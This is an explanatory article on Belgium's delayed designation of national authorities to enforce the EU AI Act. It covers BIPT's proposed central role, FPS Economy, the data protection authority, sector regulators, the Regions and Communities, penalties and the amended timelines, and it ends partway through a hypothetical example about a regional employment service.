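# Who will enforce the EU AI Act in Belgium: BIPT, FPS Economy and the delayed designation of authorities

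## What does the AI Act require Belgium to set up?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence and applies in every member state, including Belgium. Belgium has not yet appointed by law the national authorities that must enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems. On 1 December 2026, the federal bill to appoint them still needed approval from the Chamber of Representatives, the directly elected house of the federal parliament.

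The Act grades AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. High-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts CVs, marks exams or scores applicants for credit, are legal but carry strict duties. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) summarises the lighter transparency duties for synthetic content, deepfakes and AI that deals directly with people. Most duties fall on the *provider*, who develops a system and markets it under its own name, or on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

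### What the Act does by itself and what it leaves to Belgium

An EU regulation is law in all member states from the day it applies, without national parliaments having to pass their own version. (A directive binds states to a result, and each state writes its own law to reach it.) The AI Act's closing line, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, makes the Act directly applicable in all member states. A company in Ghent that sells CV-sorting software therefore has duties under the Act even if the Belgian parliament passes no law.

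The AI Act requires each member state to have authorities that enforce it, but lets the state choose them. Belgium must decide which authority opens a case, who may enter a company's premises, who sets the fine and where the company can appeal. A Belgian public body has only the powers that the law gives it, so a regulator cannot fine anyone just because a minister has announced that it will supervise AI. It first needs a designation, the legal act that appoints an authority and gives it its powers.

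### The authorities under Article 70

The main duty is in Article 70. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 70* page requires each member state to establish or designate at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority.

A **market surveillance authority** is the national body that checks AI systems on the market or in use, investigates breaches, and can order corrections or withdrawals and impose penalties. The Act's definition, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only refers to Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. The Act treats an AI system as a product, like a toy or a lift, and much of what the authorities can do to enforce it comes from product safety law.

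A **notifying authority** assesses, approves and monitors conformity assessment bodies, the private or public organisations that test and certify AI systems. It does not police the AI systems themselves. An organisation becomes a "notified body" once the authority has approved it and reported it to the Commission.

Each member state picks one of its market surveillance authorities as the **single point of contact** for the whole Act. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* describes this authority as the contact for the public, other member states and the EU.

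Each member state decides how many bodies share the work. Cyprus gave all of it to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, according to the June 2026 overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act. Belgium's government plans to divide the work by sector and give the telecoms regulator BIPT a central role.

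However many authorities Belgium designates, they must act independently, impartially and without bias. Article 70 does not require them to be outside a ministry, and at least two governments, Ireland and Hungary, have made a minister the single point of contact. Article 74 sets a stricter test for AI in policing and the courts.

The Act requires each authority to have enough permanently available staff, with combined expertise in AI technologies, data and computing, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. Member states must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether money and staff are adequate. The Act sets no minimum budget or headcount, so each state initially judges for itself what is adequate. The Commission and the European AI Board, where the member states meet,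 can comment on that judgement.

Belgium missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for all this. Article 70 sets that date only for publishing the authorities' contact details and for the first report on resources. But ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the chapter on governance has also applied since that day, and the Commission treats that date as the deadline for designating the authorities.

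Belgium must also have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other member states. A sandbox is a supervised setting in which companies can develop and test new systems for a limited time before marketing them. The 2026 amendment of the Act set this date, and its full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Approving the certifiers: Article 28

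Some high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside body before they can go on sale. This applies to certain biometric systems, and to AI in products such as medical devices where product law already requires an outside check. Without a notifying authority, Belgium cannot approve testing laboratories to do this work under the Act.

Most of Article 28 is meant to prevent conflicts of interest. According to the European Commission's *Article 28* page, a notifying authority may not sell consultancy or do any of the work that conformity assessment bodies do, and officials who assess an application may not also decide on it. The state may assign assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body, which already vouches for laboratories and certifiers in other fields.

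The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplified designation under the AI Act for organisations that already certify products. Where the product law allows it, they can file one application and go through one assessment for both that law and the AI Act. The notifying authority under the product law handles the application, unless the member state names another. Existing notified bodies for most of the product groups concerned have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

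### Which authority for which system: Article 74

Belgium has less freedom to distribute the surveillance work than Article 70 suggests, because the Act already assigns some of it, as the European Commission's *Article 74* page shows.

By default, the authority that already checks products such as toys, lifts and medical devices also supervises high-risk AI in those products. The financial supervisor is the default for high-risk AI that banks, insurers and other regulated financial institutions use in direct connection with their financial services. In appropriate circumstances, a state may choose a different authority in either case, provided it ensures that the bodies involved coordinate.

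No such exception applies to law enforcement, migration and border control, the administration of justice or democratic processes. The state must choose either the data protection authority or another body that meets the EU's conditions for data protection supervisors in policing, including full independence. The supervisor may not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity.

Providers of high-risk systems must give the market surveillance authority full access, where needed, to their documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test the system. The authority can obtain source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and has exhausted tests and checks based on the documentation or found them insufficient.

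### Rights bodies, complaints and fines: Articles 77, 85 and 99

Article 77 concerns public bodies that already protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Each member state had to list its own by 2 November 2024, and the Commission's consolidated list has 20 for Belgium. These bodies do not enforce the AI Act, but they can ask for information about AI systems when they need it for their own work. If that information does not settle whether somebody has infringed fundamental rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system.

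The Omnibus changed how rights bodies get the documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 77* prints the old and new wording together. Under the old wording, a rights body could request documentation on listed high-risk uses directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. It now requests the documentation from that authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. The right is no longer limited to the listed high-risk uses, but rights bodies must go through an authority that Belgium has not yet designated.

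Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act complain to the market surveillance authority, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. The complainant does not have to be a victim. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures, but the complainant has no right to a decision. Complainants keep any other remedies they have under EU and national law, as the European Commission's *Recital 170* confirms.

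Article 99, on penalties, is where the Act leans most heavily on national law. It sets the ceilings, which the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* reproduces:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice;
- €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including transparency;
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities or notified bodies wrong or misleading information.

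The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized firms. Belgium still has to write the penalty rules. It must decide whether an authority or a court imposes the fines, what warnings and other measures are available besides fines, what procedural safeguards apply, and to what extent public authorities can be fined. The last decision matters because the law covers policing, schools and access to public benefits.

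### What the Commission's AI Office supervises

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, does some of the supervision instead of Belgian authorities. It enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, also made it the only supervisor for two groups of AI *systems*, which the European Commission's *Article 75* page describes.

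The AI Office has exclusive power over two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model, where the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model therefore falls to the AI Office, while a recruitment tool that a Belgian start-up builds on another company's model falls to a Belgian authority. A Belgian employer that uses that chatbot to rank applicants also answers to a Belgian authority, because the AI Office's exclusive power covers deployers only when they belong to the provider's group.

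National authorities remain responsible for some exceptions to the first group: AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. It is unclear how far the last exception covers police and border systems, because it applies only to systems that fall under Article 74(6), which concerns only financial institutions.

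National authorities still have a supporting role in the AI Office's cases. They must help with inspections on their territory, and they can ask the AI Office to look into a suspected breach. They have to send such a request through their country's single point of contact, so a country without one cannot make a request. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, will supervise how the EU institutions in Brussels use AI, so no Belgian authority will have that role.

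### The dates under the amended Act

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties and added the nudification ban. The updated main dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on national authorities, penalties and general-purpose models |
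| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; national enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI "nudification" and AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The nudification ban covers more than apps made for the purpose. *brAInfood*, a guide from the Flemish knowledge centre Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij, explains that the ban also applies to providers whose systems foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material and lack adequate safeguards against it.

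Providers whose content generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to meet the transparency duty to mark synthetic output. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

None of these postponements moved the deadline for the authorities, which is still 2 August 2025.

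### The Belgian state in brief

The Act addresses "Member States", a term that in Belgium covers several governments. Belgium has a federal government, three Regions (Flemish, Walloon and Brussels-Capital) and three Communities (Flemish, French and German-speaking). The Regions are defined by territory and handle matters such as regional economic policy, employment and housing, while the Communities are defined by language and handle education, culture and parts of health and welfare. They overlap geographically, so a school and a job-placement office in the same Brussels street can fall under different governments. The Flemish Region and Community share one parliament and one government.

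Legislative powers in Belgium are generally exclusive, so only one level of government may legislate on a given matter in a given place. Federal statutes have the same rank as regional and Community decrees, unlike in Germany, where a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. When a Belgian federal statute conflicts with a decree, the Constitutional Court decides which parliament had the power to act. The federal parliament therefore cannot simply give a federal regulator authority over a matter that belongs to a Community.

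EU law does not change this division. Each level of government carries out EU rules within its own powers, but Belgium answers to the Commission as one state and cannot use its internal structure as an excuse for failing to comply.

When a task involves the powers of several levels of government, the federal state and one or more Regions or Communities can make a formal cooperation agreement. It can divide the work, set common procedures or create a joint body. The governments negotiate and sign the agreement, but if it covers matters that require legislation, binds citizens or commits public money, it takes effect only after the parliaments concerned have approved it.

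## What would BIPT and FPS Economy do?

The federal government wants the Belgian Institute for Postal Services and Telecommunications (BIPT) to lead the supervision of AI systems, with existing regulators supervising AI in their own sectors. FPS Economy, the federal economy ministry, coordinates the preparations. This is all still a plan, and on 1 December 2026 the office of Digital Minister Vanessa Matz described BIPT only as the likely authority, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

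### From the coalition agreement to the 2026 policy note

The plan dates from the coalition agreement of early 2025, on which five parties formed Prime Minister Bart De Wever's federal government. The parties agreed to give BIPT the power of "control and coordination" for three EU laws: the AI Act, the Data Act (on access to data from connected products and switching between cloud services) and the Gigabit Infrastructure Act (on building fast networks). BIPT would receive extra funding, which the digital companies concerned might have to provide.

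Maxime Prévot, then the minister responsible for BIPT, repeated this in a policy statement of 13 March 2025, the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Exposé d'orientation politique* (2025). He called BIPT the "future coordinator" under the AI Act and wrote that it was already preparing, where possible with its existing resources.

By October 2025 BIPT was describing a more limited role for itself. In its slides for the Chamber's economy committee, printed in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Het jaarverslag 2024 van het Belgisch Instituut voor Postdiensten en Telecommunicatie* (2025), BIPT presents itself as the single point of contact and the central "residual" authority, which covers whatever no other authority does. The same slide lists twelve other bodies that would work with it, along with media regulators, human rights institutions, and ombudsman and inspection services.

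Jean-Luc Crucke, who had by then taken over responsibility for BIPT, gave the fullest official statement of its role in a policy note dated 26 January 2026. He wrote that BIPT was preparing for a central, coordinating role as both market surveillance authority and notifying authority (Belgian Chamber of Representatives, *Note de politique générale*, 2026, DOC 56 1282/007). Neither Prévot's statement nor the October slides had named a notifying authority. The Act allows one body to do both jobs, as one does in Cyprus.

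### Why these texts do not designate BIPT

Several guides for companies treat the appointment as done. The compliance vendor Glacis wrote in *The EU AI Act in Belgium* (April 2026) that a government declaration of 31 January 2025 "designated" BIPT and that the coalition agreement confirmed the role. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Member State Transposition Status Tracker 2026* (2026) lists Belgium as "Proposed" but says in the same row that the declaration designated BIPT. The law firm CMS writes in *AI laws and regulation in Belgium* that BIPT "has emerged" as the market surveillance authority according to the coalition agreement. The Belgian law firm Claeys & Engels was more careful, noting after the August 2025 deadline that Belgium had no legislation on the supervisory framework.

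BIPT's tasks come from statute, chiefly the Act of 17 January 2003, so it needs legislation before it can enforce the AI Act. A coalition agreement binds the parties politically but is not legislation. A government declaration is the programme that a new prime minister presents to the Chamber when asking for its confidence, and ministers set out their plans in policy statements and policy notes. The Chamber debates these texts but does not enact them as law. In its October 2025 slides, BIPT described itself as "designated" for the Digital Services Act but wrote that its designation under the AI Act was still under way.

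The Data Act is a useful comparison because the coalition parties promised BIPT responsibility for it in the same sentence as the AI Act. On 27 March 2026 the government approved a preliminary draft bill that would amend the 2003 Act to give BIPT its role and powers under the Data Act, according to the Belgian Council of Ministers' *Mise en œuvre du règlement européen sur les données* (2026). The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Advies nr. 103/2026* (2026) describes the competent authorities, their powers and the sanctions as the core of that draft. The government would not need this bill if the coalition agreement had already empowered BIPT, and the same reasoning applies to the AI Act.

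### What BIPT brings to the job

BIPT's closest existing work to AI Act enforcement is its surveillance of radio equipment, which includes smartphones and other wireless devices. It checks whether products on the Belgian market meet EU requirements, and since 1 August 2025 those checks have included cybersecurity, according to its annual report for 2025 (BIPT, 2026). Crucke plans to build on this work for the AI Act and to add the technical and legal expertise needed for AI.

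BIPT has also set up a laboratory for the "internet of things", where its staff examine internet-connected products. Prévot suggested in March 2025 that BIPT might later extend it into a test environment for AI. In the January 2026 policy note, Crucke described the laboratory's work on connected products but announced no AI facility.

Some BIPT staff are judicial police officers, who can investigate offences and record them in official reports. Crucke wants to extend their powers to buying samples under a false identity (mystery shopping). The proposal covers radio equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb each other) and does not mention AI. Belgium will still have to provide a similar power for AI, because the EU's general law on product checks requires member states to let market surveillance authorities obtain samples under a cover identity.

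BIPT also deals with digital companies under other laws. It coordinates Belgian enforcement of the Digital Services Act, supervises the cybersecurity of digital infrastructure such as cloud services and data centres, and shares responsibility with the federal prosecutor for the EU rules on terrorist content online. It has used its roles as product authority and platform authority together to investigate online sales of unsafe or non-compliant devices. An AI app that reaches Belgian users through a foreign app store would raise much the same problem.

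BIPT's platform work has been fairly small so far. According to its slides, BIPT processed 35 complaints and 81 other reports under the Digital Services Act in the first eight months of 2025.

This experience will be more useful for some AI systems than for others. BIPT knows how to select products, request technical files, test samples and pursue manufacturers, all of which AI Act cases will require. But measuring a phone's emissions is poor preparation for judging whether a CV-sorting tool disadvantages older applicants. To judge that, BIPT would need people who can examine training data and error rates, and who know discrimination law.

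BIPT had started some of this preparation by October 2025. It was training existing staff, following the work of the European committee that writes technical standards for AI, and taking part in working groups of the European AI Board. It had also started an informal network with the other Belgian authorities. None of these activities requires formal enforcement powers.

### Staff, budget and fees

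BIPT had 228 staff in 2025 for all its work, from postal services to radio interference. Its management wrote in the annual report that the new tasks would require more staff. In January, Crucke had already called for an urgent staff increase, saying that BIPT needs many kinds of specialists. Neither document gives a number of posts for the AI Act, so nobody can yet compare the plan with Article 70's staffing requirement.

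BIPT's 2024 accounts give an idea of the resources it would start with. It took in €78.5 million and spent €79.8 million, but €30.4 million of that spending was treasury operations. That left about €49 million for everything else, including €33.3 million for staff. Almost all of the income came from telecoms operators and other users of the airwaves, who paid €55.1 million in public licence fees and €19.4 million in fees for private radio links. The postal sector contributed €3.7 million.

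The government does not want to weaken that funding to pay for AI supervision. Both ministers promised to leave the existing arrangements and BIPT's independence intact. Under Crucke's plan, BIPT will study new administrative fees for the digital companies it supervises, but only once the extent of its extra tasks is clear. There is no rate or list of payers yet.

Drawing up that list may be difficult. Licence holders pay the telecoms fees, but the AI Act has no general licence, and its duties apply to banks, hospitals and employers as well as software companies. A fee on AI developers alone would leave out many of the organisations BIPT has to supervise, while a fee on every deployer might cost more to collect than it brings in.

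In December 2026 Matz told The Brussels Times that the government had set aside public money for BIPT's new duties, but the newspaper gave no amount. This funding would at least let BIPT start work before anyone has settled the fees.

Crucke planned to ask BIPT to analyse the infringement procedure in its statute, with the aim of adapting it to the new AI powers and perhaps allowing settlements with offenders. Settlements could spare BIPT some long proceedings and free staff for more checks.

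### FPS Economy and the approval of certifiers

FPS Economy's main task is to set up the system. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, based on a 2024 survey and interviews, identifies it as the coordinator of the AI Act's implementation in Belgium. BIPT assists it and has helped draft the implementing legislation.

The government has deliberately made Matz responsible for digital legislation and given a different minister oversight of BIPT. That minister is supposed to protect BIPT's independence. In the March 2025 policy statement, Prévot justified this split by saying that writing rules and supervising compliance are better kept apart. The AI plan does not follow that principle very strictly. BIPT is helping to draft a law that it will later enforce, and FPS Economy, which coordinates the work, is also on BIPT's list of existing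 market surveillance authorities. This overlap is hard to avoid when few officials know the subject, but FPS Economy will need some internal separation between the two roles if it supervises products under rules it helped to prepare.

FPS Economy's role in approving certifiers, which the Act calls conformity assessment bodies, is less clear. Crucke's policy note makes BIPT the notifying authority, the body that approves certifiers. Neither the note nor the two official texts of 2025 gives FPS Economy this role. The 2025 texts therefore do not support the idea that the government first chose FPS Economy and then changed its mind.

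BELAC, the Belgian accreditation body, is part of FPS Economy and already assesses whether laboratories and certifiers are competent. Under Article 28, Belgium could let BELAC assess a laboratory's competence while BIPT takes responsibility for notifying the laboratory to the Commission. BIPT would then not need to build its own assessment service for what may be only a handful of applicants. This is only a legal possibility, and Crucke's note does not mention BELAC.

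Some approvals may also bypass BIPT, because the combined applications that the 2026 amendment introduced go by default to the notifying authority under the product law. A certifier of medical devices that wants to add AI might then never apply to BIPT.

### Which regulator would supervise which systems?

No Belgian law has confirmed any of the allocations below. "Proposed" means BIPT or a minister's office has named the body for a role under the AI Act. "Inferred" means the specific task follows from the defaults in Article 74 or from the body's existing work.

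| AI systems | Likely authority | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as "nudification" | BIPT, with sector bodies | Proposed |
| Smartphones and other radio equipment | BIPT | Body proposed; task inferred |
| Hiring tools and other listed uses without a sector authority | BIPT | Residual role proposed; uses inferred |
| Medical devices | Federal Agency for Medicines and Health Products (FAMHP) | Body proposed; task inferred |
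| Financial services | National Bank of Belgium and the markets authority FSMA | Bodies proposed; tasks inferred |
| Toys, lifts and similar products | FPS Economy | Body proposed; task inferred |
| Machinery and work equipment | FPS Employment, FPS Economy or both | Bodies proposed; division inferred |
| Transport equipment | FPS Mobility | Body proposed; task inferred |

Medical devices are the simplest case because FAMHP already supervises them, so a manufacturer of AI-assisted diagnostic equipment would deal with an authority it knows. In finance the type of institution is clear, but BIPT's slide does not divide the work between the National Bank, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and FSMA, which supervises markets and how firms treat customers. Both could have reason to examine a credit-scoring system.

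Responsibility for machinery is less clear. FPS Employment is the natural candidate for machines used at work and FPS Economy for consumer products, but many machines are sold to both businesses and consumers. FPS Mobility may have only a small role, because under Article 2 of the AI Act most high-risk rules do not apply directly to AI in cars, trains and aircraft, and transport law sets the requirements instead.

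It is less clear who would supervise hiring software. FPS Employment knows the workplace, but a CV-sorting program is a listed high-risk use and usually not part of a regulated product, so the default for products does not apply. If BIPT is the residual authority, as it describes itself, it would supervise the program unless the law names someone else. AI in policing and justice needs a supervisor that meets the stricter independence test, so the data protection authorities would have a role. BIPT's list also includes the Communities' media regulators.

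### One regulator or many?

The main Belgian argument for concentrating the work in one authority comes from Prévot's policy statement. Prévot argued that digital markets differ from traditional regulated sectors and require specific expertise, and that BIPT already has the technical, economic and legal knowledge to take on new digital tasks. AI specialists are also scarce, and eight small teams would compete for the same people. A single authority can also notice when a bank, a hospital and a temp agency all use the same faulty system.

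I think this is a good argument for choosing BIPT over a new agency. It is a much weaker argument for having BIPT supervise everything, because knowing about networks and platforms does not equip an inspector to judge whether a diagnostic tool is safe for patients.

Matz has defended the sector-based approach with BIPT at its centre. It fits Article 74 and spares manufacturers a second inspector for the same product. Matz also acknowledged that it requires more legal work, because Belgium has to formally appoint several authorities instead of one. That extra work has already contributed to the delay.

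The other problem will come later. A company that sells one AI model to insurers, employers and device makers could face three or four Belgian authorities, each interpreting the same rules on data quality or human oversight in its own way. This problem also exists between countries. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* (2025) contrasts that number with a regulation that is supposed to be uniform.

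Belgium's compromise is fairly typical. The study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that the few draft national frameworks available shortly before the August 2025 deadline mostly centralised the notifying authorities and spread market surveillance over many bodies. Whether the compromise works in Belgium will depend on how much BIPT can do when another authority disagrees with it. As the single point of contact, BIPT can pass on files and organise meetings, but that role alone does not let it overrule FAMHP or the National Bank. The political texts give BIPT "coordination" without defining it, so the implementing law will have to settle who decides when two authorities both claim a case or neither wants it.

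## How would powers be shared with the data protection authority, the Regions and the Communities?

The plan to give BIPT the central role leaves open how it would share powers with the data protection authority and with the Regions and Communities. The data protection authority, the Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit (GBA), already supervises many AI systems under privacy law. The Regions and Communities have exclusive powers over fields in which the AI Act applies, such as education and job placement.

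### What the GBA can already do

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies to any AI system that processes personal data. The GBA enforces it in Belgium and needs no designation under the AI Act to do so. It can issue warnings and reprimands, order an organisation to bring its processing into line with the law, and restrict or ban the processing. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

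A temp agency that feeds old job applications into a ranking tool without a legal basis could therefore face a ban now. But the GBA can judge only how the agency handles personal data. The GDPR does not let the GBA enforce the AI Act's rules on technical documentation or risk management, or regulate AI that uses no personal data, such as a control system in a water network.

### The GBA as a fundamental-rights body

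The GBA also fits Article 77's description of rights bodies, because data protection is a fundamental right in EU law. CMS and Glacis both count 21 such bodies in Belgium, while the Commission lists 20. The Commission keeps updating its list, which may explain the difference.

RGPD's *Article 77 Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights* reproduces the amended text, which lets fundamental rights bodies get AI Act documents from the market surveillance authority in accessible language and a machine-readable format.

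The new route is a useful extra for the GBA, which can already demand information from organisations under the GDPR and so does not have to wait for BIPT. An equality body with weaker investigative powers depends much more on the new route.

### AI in policing, migration and justice

The GBA could also become a market surveillance authority for the fields listed in Article 74(8), such as policing, migration and justice, where the independence test is stricter. This would be a new task for the GBA. The Supervisory Body for Police Information (COC in Dutch) already supervises how the Belgian police handle personal data, and Belgium could choose it instead if it meets that test.

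No public Belgian proposal seems to settle who gets this role. Belgium could follow its existing division of data protection work, with the COC taking facial recognition for the police and the GBA taking AI for asylum decisions. Neither body would then have to learn a new sector, but this split is only an inference from what they do today. Belgium would also still have to decide who supervises any system that the police and the immigration service use together.

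The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national privacy authorities meet, has recommended that member states give the Article 74(8) role to data protection authorities, as quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024). The EDPB also wants states to consider these authorities for most other listed high-risk uses and to make them the single points of contact. The advice is not binding, and the EDPB's members would gain from it.

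Other governments have followed it to different degrees. Luxembourg's draft law would make the privacy authority both the main market surveillance authority and the single point of contact, according to the Future of Life Institute. Denmark named its privacy authority as one of three market surveillance authorities, alongside the digital agency and the Court Administration. Belgium would be closer to Denmark if it keeps BIPT as the single point of contact and gives the GBA any market surveillance role.

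### A dispute over the Data Act

The data protection authority (Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit, GBA) and BIPT have not yet had to divide any AI Act cases, but the government has already tried to divide their work under the Data Act. The GBA's objections are in its *Advies nr. 103/2026 van 20 mei 2026* (2026), an opinion on the draft bill that would give BIPT its Data Act powers. Digital Minister Vanessa Matz requested the opinion, which also includes her replies to the GBA's questions.

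The Data Act requires member states to designate competent authorities, and the Belgian draft designates only BIPT. But the Act itself makes data protection authorities responsible for its application where personal data are concerned. The two sides disagree about how far that responsibility goes.

The draft describes the GBA's field as the "protection" of personal data. The GBA prefers "processing", because it is easier to establish whether somebody processes personal data than whether a case concerns the protection of that data. It considers the two regulators' powers mutually exclusive, so that it alone supervises the processing of personal data when the Data Act is applied. It also asked the government to state expressly that BIPT's power is "subject to" the GBA's. The minister answered that the draft stays close to the wording of the EU regulation, that "without prejudice to" is clear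 enough, and that a protocol between the regulators will fill in the details.

The minister also reads the GBA's powers more narrowly than the GBA does. In her view, the GBA mainly enforces privacy law and can punish breaches of the Data Act itself only under three of the Act's chapters. The GBA replied that the clause on those chapters only sets the level of certain fines, and does not limit which rules it may supervise or its power to issue orders and bans. The GBA's reading is stronger, since the Data Act gives it a general supervisory task in one article and deals with fines in another.

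Both companies and individuals can complain under the Data Act, whereas GDPR complaints normally come from the people whose data are at stake. The draft does not adapt the GBA's complaints procedure to this difference. The GBA asked the government to at least confirm in the explanatory memorandum that the existing procedure covers the additional complainants.

The government also plans a central desk at BIPT for questions about EU digital law. Setting it up requires a separate bill. Matz said the desk will at first only take questions about the AI Act. The GBA wants more than a helpdesk, and asks that the desk inform the other authorities of every request, forward each one to the right authority, and let an authority claim a case that went to another authority.

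Under the draft, BIPT must tell the GBA about complaints and infringement cases under the same three chapters if they may involve the protection of personal data. The GBA wants this duty to cover the whole Data Act and BIPT's other initiatives. It also wants to make the final decision on whether personal data are involved. This is understandable, because the GBA cannot claim a case it doesn't know about.

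The principle of *ne bis in idem* forbids the state to punish somebody twice for the same facts. The draft leaves it to the protocol between BIPT and the privacy authorities to set out how this principle applies. The GBA thinks that overlap should not occur if its own dividing line holds, but that parliament should give it priority in any remaining conflict. Matz replied that mixed cases are hard to foresee and that the regulators should work out the arrangements from experience. The GBA agreed that experience is valuable, and accepted that the two regulators need to coordinate when one company processes both personal and non-personal data.

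The AI Act has no clause giving privacy authorities a general power to enforce it wherever personal data are involved, though much of the GBA's argument depends on one. Outside the Article 74(8) fields, the GBA could not claim exclusive supervision of a system because it involves personal data. For example, BIPT could examine a CV-sorting tool under the AI Act while the GBA examines the same tool under the GDPR.

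That strengthens the practical objections, because overlap would be routine. Almost every AI system that makes decisions about people uses personal data. A biased training set might breach both the AI Act's rules on data quality and the GDPR's principle of fairness. Article 99 of the AI Act requires authorities to take account of fines other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct, but it does not set out which authority acts first. A protocol is enough to arrange the exchange of files, but a company facing two fines needs a legal rule on which authority acts first.

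### What the Regions and Communities control

AI that marks exams, assigns pupils to schools or detects cheating operates in the Communities' policy areas, as does AI in the media. Job placement tools fall mainly to the Regions. Each of these governments also has its own administration, which may use AI to assess subsidy applications or answer citizens' questions.

The federal state has a good claim to supervise AI as a product. It sets product standards and has powers over competition, consumer protection, telecommunications, labour law, the police, the courts and the financial sector. BIPT could therefore probably check whether the maker of an exam-marking program has the right documentation, even though the program is sold to schools.

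Whether BIPT could enter a Flemish school to see how teachers use the program is less clear. The AI Act requires deployers to follow the instructions and organise human oversight, and in a school these duties come close to the organisation of teaching. A federal lawyer could argue that they are still product rules when applied in a classroom, while a Community could answer that supervising how its schools assess pupils is part of education. Both arguments are plausible, and a cooperation agreement would let the governments settle the matter without a legal ruling.

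### How Belgium did it for online platforms

Belgium has already negotiated such an agreement for the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to the Flemish authorities (Vlaamse overheid), the agreement makes BIPT the "interfederal" coordinator. BIPT is also the competent authority for federal matters, while three media regulators are competent for the Communities: the CSA (French), the VRM (Flemish) and the Medienrat (German-speaking).

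BIPT receives complaints from users, and each of the four regulators decides on matters within its own powers. For example, BIPT's press release *Digital Services Act* (18 November 2025) describes how the regulators approved Belgium's first "trusted flaggers". Platforms must give priority to these organisations' reports of illegal content. BIPT, the CSA and the Medienrat each approved Unia, the public body that combats discrimination. The VRM instead approved the Flemish Human Rights Institute (VMRI).

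So it took four decisions to give two organisations the same European status. The arrangement worked, and platforms must now prioritise reports from both. But an AI developer who needed a single answer about a product would find it cumbersome.

The agreement also left existing supervisors in place. The explanatory memorandum in the Belgische Kamer van volksvertegenwoordigers' *Wetsontwerp houdende instemming met het samenwerkingsakkoord van 13 februari 2024* (2024) describes the DSA as a general layer over sectoral laws. The police still look for terrorist content, the Economic Inspection deals with unfair trading, and the data protection authority (GBA) acts against breaches of privacy law. The plan for the AI Act has much the same structure.

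The DSA arrangement took almost two years to reach the Chamber. The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, and it became fully applicable on 17 February 2024. The agreement submitted to the Chamber is dated 13 February 2024, four days earlier. FPS Economy (SPF Economie in French) also produced a later version, *Projet d’accord de coopération du 3 mai 2024* (2024), which suggests that the text was not quite finished in February. The federal government submitted its approval bill on 8 October 2024.

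An agreement on the AI Act might be harder to reach than the one on the DSA. The DSA agreement has four parties, the federal state and the three Communities, because the regional interest was mainly the media. The AI Act also affects job placement and regional administration, so the Regions would have reason to join. The governments would then have to agree on employment services and schools as well as broadcasters.

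### What the Regions and Communities have said about the AI Act

Little public information is available on how these powers would be shared. In a document on media policy, the Vlaamse overheid mentions the AI Act while discussing a reform of the VRM, its media regulator, and promises to consider the supervision of relevant EU regulations in that reform. This suggests that Flanders may want to give the VRM a role. The document does not specify which AI systems the VRM would supervise, and it does not mention schools or employment services.

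The OECD lists three bodies where federal and regional officials can discuss the matter: the Economic Interministerial Commission, the federal directorate-general for European affairs and an advisory Orientation Committee, set up in May 2024, which includes regional authorities. The existence of these bodies does not show whether the Regions and Communities have accepted or refused BIPT as supervisor of AI in their fields. They did sign an agreement on the DSA, but that law touched fewer of their powers.

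### Example: a regional employment service ranks jobseekers

Suppose a public employment service, such as VDAB in Flanders, used AI to rank jobseekers for a vacancy. This ranking tool is hypothetical, but VDAB had more AI applications in use than any other Flemish public body in a government scan, according to workshop slides published by IBR-IRE, the Belgian institute of company auditors.

The AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to such a tool before December 2027, but the GDPR and anti-discrimination law apply already.

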